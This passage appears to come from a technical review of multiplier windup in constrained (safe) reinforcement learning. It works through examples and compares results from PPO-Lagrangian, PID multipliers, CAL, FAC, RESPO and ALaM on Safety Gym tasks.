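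In the revision's results for PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards, gradient ascent returned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06, and the fixed multiplier returned 5.80 at a cost of 8.49. The cost limit was 10, so both agents used most of the allowed cost, and gradient ascent earned 14% more return. A multiplier that was still wound up would not produce this result.

On Ant, with a cost limit of 25, the multiplier learned by gradient ascent gave a return of 3,387 at a cost of 27.75, slightly over the limit. The fixed multiplier gave a return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,698, at a cost of 0.52. That is about 2% of the limit, so the agent was over-conservative even though a fixed multiplier has no integral term to wind up.

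The large spread suggests that some runs failed badly and others did not. For example, four runs at −11,000 and six at 3,000 would give a mean of −2,600 and a standard deviation of about 6,900. The failed policies more likely wasted effort on large, useless movements than stood still like the robot parked in a corner. Ant's usual reward gives points for staying upright and subtracts points for motor effort, so a robot that stood still would not lose thousands of points.

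Ant has policies with high return and almost no cost, but the failed fixed-multiplier runs did not find one. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trained Ant with a safety method for off-policy algorithms, which also learn from stored experience. One of their agents returned 2,829 (standard deviation 56) at a cost of 0.59.

Gradient ascent also brought costs close to all six limits, from 10 to 200, in the broader test of the first version. Long training gives even a badly wound-up multiplier time to recover, so these results are evidence against permanent windup at ordinary limits but provide little information about temporary windup earlier in training.

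### What the last 5% of training hides

Spoor and colleagues average the return and cost over the last 5% of training. If the revision still uses the first version's 20,000 steps per update, a run of 35 million steps has 1,750 updates, and the average covers only the last 88.

In the example with a limit of d = 1, ten bad updates at the start raise λ to 12.4, and λ then takes 1,040 updates to fall back to 2. The robot could stay parked for 60% of the run and still have about 600 updates to recover before the averaging begins. The final return could look normal even though the agent had wasted 20 million steps. In the first version's shorter runs of 500 updates, the robot would still be parked at the end, and this would show in the average.

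Both versions therefore also plot λ during training. In the first version's plots, which average six seeds, λ oscillates under gradient ascent and moves much more steadily under the PID update. The cost is unstable near the limit with both methods. Averaging can hide windup in individual runs, because the mean curve is flatter when λ peaks at different times in different seeds.

The first version also reports how often the cost exceeded 25 after it first reached the limit, and the best return from then on with the cost within the limit.

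| Task | Share of steps in violation, gradient ascent | Share of steps in violation, PID | Best return, gradient ascent | Best return, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | Never reached the limit | 18.76 | No result |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

A wound-up multiplier would keep the cost under the limit for a long time after the first crossing, so the share of violations would be small. Shares near 45% fit a cost that swings around the limit or stays near it. On Push1, the PID agent's best return was higher than that of gradient ascent, which suggests that its 2.2% share of violations was not a sign of over-caution.

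The PID multiplier is probably steady because its gains are very small. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. With a limit of 25, the proportional term can lower λ by at most 0.0025, which is almost nothing. The integral term is slow too. If the robot's cost stayed at 50, λ would rise by 0.0025 per update and take 1,600 updates, or 32 million steps, to reach 4. This may be why the Goal1 agent never reached the limit. The experiment tested only these gains, as the paper acknowledges, so it doesn't show how a well-tuned proportional term affects windup.

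### Separating windup from other causes of low return

An agent's return may be low because its multiplier has wound up, its cost limit leaves little reward to earn, its cost estimate is too high, or its policy no longer tries new actions. Logs of the measured cost and λ narrow down the possible causes, and changing one factor at a time can identify the right one.

| Cause | Measured cost | Multiplier | Change that should restore the return |
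|---|---|---|---|
| Windup | Far below the limit | Above λ*, falling by almost ηd per update | Lower λ to λ* |
| Tight limit | Close to the limit | Roughly steady | Raise the limit |
| Overestimated cost | Below the limit for good | Steady above λ*, or still rising | Update λ from measured costs |
| Lost randomness | Near zero | At or below λ* | Widen the spread of actions, or restart the policy |

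A sweep of fixed multipliers can supply the λ* needed to test for windup. The experimenter copies a run while its cost is far below the limit, sets λ to λ* in the copy, and continues training both. If the copy's return recovers much sooner, the high multiplier was holding it down. If neither recovers, the experimenter can train a new policy from scratch at λ*. Success would show that the old policy was stuck, but failure would be ambiguous because a fixed penalty can itself prevent learning, as in the Ant runs.

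Setting λ to zero in the copy is an easier test that needs no estimate of λ*. A policy that still explores should soon earn more reward and incur more cost. If neither changes, the penalty is no longer the obstacle. The agents of Spoor and colleagues could be vulnerable to a loss of exploration, because their training objective had no entropy bonus. A record of the policy's entropy in the failed Ant runs would show whether they stopped exploring.

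To judge whether a limit is tight, it helps to know what returns other agents achieve under it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues on PointGoal1, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm TD3 returned 22.7 at a cost of 4.1 under a limit of 5, and only slightly more, 23.5, under a limit of 25. Its return under the stricter limit was more than three times the 6.62 that the PPO agent achieved under a limit of 10. The two studies use different training budgets and evaluation methods, so the ratio is rough, but the limit alone can hardly explain the PPO agent's low return.

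The same study shows why one low average is not enough for a diagnosis. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, returned 1,953 on Ant under a limit of 5, 964 under a limit of 15 and 1,331 under a limit of 25. A looser limit cannot lower the best achievable return, so differences between runs must outweigh the effect of the limit. The cost of 0.97 under the limit of 15 looks like collapse, but the standard deviation of the return was 1,358, and SAC's objective rewards randomness, which makes a loss of exploration less likely. Without a plot of λ for each seed, windup, an error in the cost estimate and ordinary instability all remain possible causes.

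### When the cost estimate is wrong

PPO-Lagrangian usually updates the multiplier λ from the measured cost of complete episodes. Off-policy Lagrangian methods often use a cost critic's prediction instead, so errors in that prediction directly affect λ.

Suppose the critic's estimate exceeds the true cost by a constant b. Gradient ascent stops changing λ when the estimate equals the cost limit d, so the true cost settles at d − b. With d = 25 and b = 5, the hazard-crossing robot settles at 20 hazard steps and earns 89 instead of 100. The shortfall lasts as long as the bias does. Reducing the accumulated sum would not help, because the sum is computed correctly from biased estimates.

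With a strict limit, the same bias can cause unlimited windup. If d = 5 and b = 6, the critic estimates a cost of 6 for a parked robot whose true cost is zero. The error is then at least +1 at every update, so λ rises forever. An anti-windup rule could only stop the growth at a cap. If b is negative, the critic underestimates the cost, which causes a steady-state violation.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the off-policy baseline SAC-Lag on two tasks. They compared its critic's cost estimates during training with the average discounted cost of 100 real episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the agent often broke the cost limit.

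The explanation starts with noise in the critic's cost estimates, which leads to underestimation. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 9 three times out of four and 11 otherwise, an average of 9.5. The critic then trains its predictions for earlier states on such estimates, so the errors can accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value Wu and colleagues used, a shortfall of 0.1 at every step can add up to about 10.

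Such errors do less harm in a reward critic. If all its estimates are too low by the same amount, the ranking of actions doesn't change and the policy still improves. But the multiplier rises or falls depending on whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit, so a small error near the limit can reverse its update.

The cost sum and its limit also need to use the same discounting. Twenty-five hazard steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode have a discounted sum of only 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. Comparing that sum with an undiscounted limit of 25 would allow ten times the intended number of hazard steps.

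#### A deliberately cautious estimate

Wu and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL). It trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, four for simulated walking robots and six for Safety Gym tasks. CAL replaces the single cost estimate with the critics' mean plus k times their standard deviation, which leaves a margin where the critics disagree. In nearly all tasks, k is 0.5. If four critics estimate 22, 24, 26 and 28, the mean is 25 and CAL uses about 26.1.

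This correction replaces a bias toward violations with a bias toward caution, and that caution can resemble windup. In the ablation, setting k = 0 led to many more violations, and the agent never settled within the limit on two of the button tasks. Setting k too high lowered the reward. The margin should shrink as the critics agree more, and in the tests the cautious estimate gradually approached the cost measured in real episodes.

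CAL's second change acts on the multiplier. The policy update replaces λ with

λ̃ = max(0, λ − κ(d − Ĵ_C)),

where Ĵ_C is the cautious estimate and κ is a positive setting. The formula adds the same correction as the proportional term of the PID update, with κ in the place of K_P. One reason Wu and colleagues give for it is that it prevents needless further cuts in cost when the constraint holds but λ is still high.

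At the default κ = 10, the correction is strong even when d = 1. A multiplier that had wound up to 12.4 would give an effective penalty of 2.4 as soon as the estimated cost reached zero. But any bias in the cost estimate carries over to the correction. If the critics estimated a parked robot's cost at 0.5, the effective penalty would still be 7.4.

In experiments with κ = 0, performance oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and compliance. Larger values reduced the swings but slowed the growth of reward. The default of 10 did not suit every task, and Wu and colleagues used 100 for Ant and 1,000 for two other robots. They also extended the damped-oscillator analysis to show that a large enough κ makes the system settle near a local optimum.

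On the benchmark tasks, CAL learned faster than three off-policy baselines, including SAC with a PID multiplier, and broke the limit less during training. CAL updated its networks more often than the baselines, about 20 times per environment step on most tasks. Giving the baselines more updates on two tasks raised their reward but did not make them comply better with the limit, so too few updates do not explain their violations.

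Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The bidding policy could change only once a week and had to keep each advertiser's return on investment above a target. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 in normalized units, compared with 96 for the best of the four baselines, and missed the target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5%. The test supports the method as a whole but doesn't separate the effect of the cautious estimate from that of the modified multiplier.

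#### Calibration against measured cost

Liu and colleagues correct for the bias more directly. Their correction is the critic's mean estimate minus the mean measured cost of the current epoch's episodes. They call it a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different remaining lengths of an episode.

The correction applies only when the algorithm searches for a safer action near the one the policy proposes. The multiplier λ still learns from the uncorrected critic, so a biased estimate can move it in the wrong direction. A more complete fix would update λ from the measured episode cost, as PPO-Lagrangian does, but this requires waiting for episodes to finish.

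The method also has a second multiplier, μ, which weights the distance between the proposed action and the safer one. It grows whenever the search finds a safer action, and by design it never decreases, so that the pull toward safety returns at full strength whenever the policy leaves the safe region. While the search finds nothing safer, the distance is zero and a large μ has no effect. But if the corrected critic still overestimates the cost, the search keeps finding "safer" actions for a policy that already complies, and μ keeps growing.

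## A separate multiplier for every state (2021–2026)

The methods so far apply the same multiplier to every state, and the limit applies to the average cost over all starting states. A policy can meet this limit and still be unsafe from many of those states. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) examined TRPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym's button task. The average cost was close to the limit, but about half of the states in a training batch exceeded it.

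The FAC algorithm applies the cost limit d to each state separately. It requires V_C(s) ≤ d, where V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost of following the policy from state s onward. Each state therefore needs its own multiplier. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many states, so FAC uses a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier λ(s). This multiplier can be large beside a hazard and zero on open floor.

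### States that no policy can make safe

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, it will crash whatever the policy does. Such a state is called infeasible.

FAC trains the network by gradient ascent on its weights w:

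w ← w + α(V_C(s) − d)∇λ(s),

where α is the step size. In an infeasible state, V_C(s) − d is positive under every policy, so every update from that state raises its multiplier. This is the whole proof of the paper's claim that the multiplier of an infeasible state goes to infinity. Ma and colleagues use the growth as a signal:

| λ(s) | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Zero | The state is safe with room to spare |
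| Positive and finite | The state is at the limit |
| Infinite | No policy can meet the limit from this state |

In their Safety Gym experiments, Ma and colleagues treated any multiplier above 2 as infinite. They chose this threshold based on the ratio between the average gradients of reward and cost.

The signal takes many visits to develop. Suppose the best policy leaves V_C(s) 4 above the limit, and each visit raises λ(s) by 0.01 times the error. The multiplier reaches 2 after 50 visits but is 0.8 after 20, so a rarely visited infeasible state looks like one whose cost is at the limit. The proof also leaves out the weights that states share. Updates from safe states can lower an infeasible state's multiplier through these weights.

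FAC did make individual episodes safer. The limit allowed unsafe actions in up to 10% of steps, and Ma and colleagues counted how many of 100 test episodes were dangerous, meaning that they exceeded this limit. Each cell gives the return, the share of unsafe steps and the number of dangerous episodes.

| Task | FAC | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, buttons | 17.08, 6.4%, 3 | 18.76, 10.5%, 52 | 20.48, 11.1%, 66 |
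| Car, goals | 7.51, 6.1%, 8 | 12.49, 12.3%, 69 | 10.99, 9.8%, 47 |

FAC reached only about 60% of its cost limit and had a lower return than both baselines. Some of the lost return is due to the stricter requirement, and some may come from multipliers that are too high. The learning curves show return and cost but not λ(s), so they don't show how much each factor contributes.

Ma and colleagues also present a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, per-state limits yield at least as much return as a limit on the average. Another of their theorems undercuts this claim, because it shows that if every starting state is feasible, every policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average. The per-state problem therefore chooses from a smaller set of policies, so its best return can't be higher.

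### Windup without an end

Ordinary windup ends when the policy complies for long enough. In an infeasible state the policy never complies, so the sum never unwinds. In one of FAC's test episodes, the multiplier exceeded the threshold when a moving block came close and dropped quickly once the block moved away. It dropped because the robot had reached a different state, and the network's value for the earlier state was as high as before.

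In an infeasible state, the agent can no longer avoid a breach, so it should ignore reward and take the safest action. A large λ(s) makes it do so. But one policy network serves all states, and the penalty's gradient grows in proportion to λ(s), so a few infeasible states can dominate the network's updates and harm the policy in other states. Dividing each state's objective by 1 + λ(s) prevents this.

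With a limit of zero, the problem extends to states that a policy could make safe. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the multiplier can then only rise, because the most it can fall in one update, ηd, is zero. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran PPO-Lagrangian with this limit in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and it rarely broke the constraint but earned almost no reward. FAC was also conservative with this limit.

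Some later methods limit this growth by capping the multiplier. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) does so and proves that its solution approaches that of the exact problem as the cap goes to infinity. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) and *FAWAC* (2024) also use caps.

Yu and colleagues also replace the cost with a signed measure of danger, the worst value that a safety function reaches in the future. In one task, a simulated drone must fly between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the ground. At a steady height of 1 metre the measure is −0.5, so the multiplier falls in proportion to the margin, however strict the constraint is. The multiplier therefore unwinds faster in safe states, but it still climbs to the cap in infeasible ones.

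Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, reduces this growth by weighting the multiplier's update by 1 − p(s), where p(s) is the estimated probability that even the safest policy would break the constraint from state s. Like conditional integration, this stops the multiplier from growing when further growth cannot help. But RESPO allows no cost at all, so its multiplier still cannot fall. When Ganai and colleagues updated the estimate of p(s) too slowly, the agent became conservative and lost reward, which they attribute to the multiplier growing very large in the meantime.

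### How high multipliers spread

A network cannot change its output for one state alone. For a small update caused by the error e(s) in state s, the multiplier of another state s′ changes by about

α e(s) ∇λ(s)·∇λ(s′).

The dot product measures how much the two states depend on the same weights, and it is usually large for similar states.

Suppose an infeasible state has an error of 4, and a nearby state is perfectly safe under a limit of d = 1, so its error is −1. Let the dot product be 1 for each state with itself and 0.5 between the two. With α = 0.5, an update on both raises the infeasible state's multiplier by 0.5 × (4 − 0.5) = 1.75. It also raises the safe state's multiplier by 0.5 × (−1 + 2) = 0.5, even though that state is already as safe as possible. A strict limit makes this more likely, because the safe state's error cannot fall below −d.

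In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers. One is this over-penalizing of safe regions near hazards. The other is that, as the policy changes, training batches contain fewer states from some dangerous areas, and updates elsewhere can erase the high multipliers there, so those areas are penalized too little.

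### The quadratic penalty in ALaM

Their method, ALaM, changes both the penalty and the way the network learns. Write e(s) = V_C(s) − d for the error in state s. A standard Lagrangian adds λ(s)e(s) to the policy's loss. The augmented Lagrangian, an older tool from optimization, adds a quadratic term:

λ(s)e(s) + ½ρe(s)²,

where ρ is the penalty factor. The formula applies while λ(s) + ρe(s) is positive. Below that point the penalty is constant, so a policy gains nothing from being safer still. The effective weight on cost is the slope of the penalty,

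max(0, λ(s) + ρe(s)).

With λ(s) = 2 and ρ = 5, an error of 1 raises the weight to 7 before the multiplier has changed. In CAL, Wu and colleagues apply the same correction to a single multiplier, using κ instead of ρ. ALaM raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5, whenever a measure of the average violation exceeds 1/ρ.

Like the proportional term of a PID multiplier, the correction does little to reduce an excessive multiplier when the limit is strict. ALaM's experiments limit the discounted number of unsafe steps from each state to d = 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.99. If unsafe steps are spread evenly, that is about one in a 1,000-step episode. With this limit and ρ = 5, the quadratic term can lower the weight by at most ρd = 0.5.

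Zhang and colleagues introduce this tolerance of 0.1 to avoid overly conservative policies. Without it, the multiplier's target could never fall at all.

### Regression toward a target

The new multiplier should equal the effective weight that the policy has just faced, so ALaM computes a target for each state,

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρe(s)),

and trains the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Each multiplier update takes five small gradient steps.

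For an unclipped target, the first of these steps has the same direction as gradient ascent. The benefit comes from later steps, which correct the first step's effect on neighbouring states if the target stays fixed. The table continues the two-state example, with both multipliers starting at 2 and ρ = 1. Each cell gives the total change in the infeasible state's multiplier, followed by the total change in its safe neighbour's.

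| Steps taken | Gradient ascent | Regression to a fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.75, +0.50 | +1.75, +0.50 |
| 3 | +5.25, +1.50 | +2.92, +0.03 |
| 5 | +8.75, +2.50 | +3.41, −0.41 |

With regression, the safe state's multiplier first rises and then falls toward its target of 1. But the loss as printed computes the target from the network's current output. If a program recomputes the target at each of the five steps, every unclipped step is gradient ascent again and the correction disappears.

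### Infeasible states and the convergence proof

ALaM caps ρ but not λ(s). In an infeasible state, the target is above the current output at every update, so the multiplier never settles. Such states are common, and ALaM does not handle them separately. For example, a robot already inside a hazard has V_C(s) ≥ 1, ten times the tolerance. Its multiplier therefore reflects the violation accumulated so far in training and would be higher after a longer run.

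Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution and that every limit point of the policies is globally optimal. The convergence is "weak" in the mathematical sense, so averages over regions of states converge, but the value at a single state need not. The proof assumes that

- the return is concave in the policy, and V_C(s) is convex in it for every state,
- both are bounded and continuous,
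- the network can represent any multiplier function exactly, and
- each policy update finds the exact optimum.

Neural network policies don't satisfy these conditions. The proof also uses the distance to an optimal multiplier, but the listed assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. None exists if some starting state is infeasible, and there may be none when the limit is zero. For the robot that earns 20√c with c hazard steps, reward rises so steeply near c = 0 that no finite penalty keeps c at zero.

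Where the proof applies, it shows that windup is limited. The multipliers' overall distance from their optimal values never increases, so if they start at zero, their overall size never exceeds twice that of the optimal ones. But the proof assumes an exact policy update, which removes the lag that causes windup.

### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps each. Four of the seven baselines combined soft actor-critic with FAC's multiplier network, a single multiplier, a PID multiplier, or an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier. A fifth, based on *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), updates the policy separately inside and outside the feasible region. The other two, P3O and CRPO, learn only from newly collected data.

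ALaM had the best combination of normalized return and cost, averaged over the last 10% of training. The single multiplier and FAC's network oscillated strongly. The PID and single-multiplier augmented versions were steadier but often had lower returns. On the button tasks, the PID multiplier, FAC's network and the feasible-region method were too conservative, while the single multiplier, P3O and CRPO far exceeded the cost limit. P3O and CRPO may have needed more data, since Spoor and colleagues trained comparable agents for 10 to 35 million steps.

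The paper reports these results only as curves and normalized averages, so the size of ALaM's advantage in raw return is not available. In an ablation that replaced the regression with gradient ascent but kept the quadratic penalty, training oscillated more and both return and compliance got worse, which is good evidence for the regression. No run removed only the quadratic penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

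Maps of the learned multipliers are the only direct evidence of whether the policy becomes too cautious in safe states near hazards. In the goal task, ALaM's multipliers separated the obstacles from the open floor. They rose around the obstacles as the robot's speed increased, as they should, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. FAC's network gave high values almost everywhere at high speed.

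The maps suggest that ALaM spreads penalties less, but they don't show whether its boundary is in the right place. That could be checked state by state by training a multiplier network on a task whose safe states are known. Yu and colleagues used one in which an object must stay within 5 units of the centre and can brake at no more than 0.5 units per second squared. Moving toward the edge at 2 units per second, it needs 4 units to stop, so it is safe 4.5 units from the edge but not 3.5.

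### A constraint that every state can meet

The choice of constraint can also eliminate infeasible states. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained robots to plug in a phone charger, hang up a snack packet and align a piece of cloth, with a person correcting the robot when necessary. A model predicts how the person would correct each proposed action, and the constraint limits how far the policy may depart from that prediction. A softplus network outputs the multiplier λ(s) for each state, and the policy's loss is divided by 1 + λ(s).

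The policy can always meet this constraint by choosing the predicted correction, so no state's multiplier has to grow forever. Over the three tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for the better of two other reinforcement learning methods. The comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect.

Multipliers can also rise when the model of the person's corrections becomes overconfident. The constraint divides each squared departure by the predicted variance of those corrections. If the predicted standard deviation shrinks tenfold, the same departure counts a hundred times as much, and λ(s) climbs although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. Zhao and colleagues update the model only after a set number of new corrections, partly to prevent this collapse in variance.
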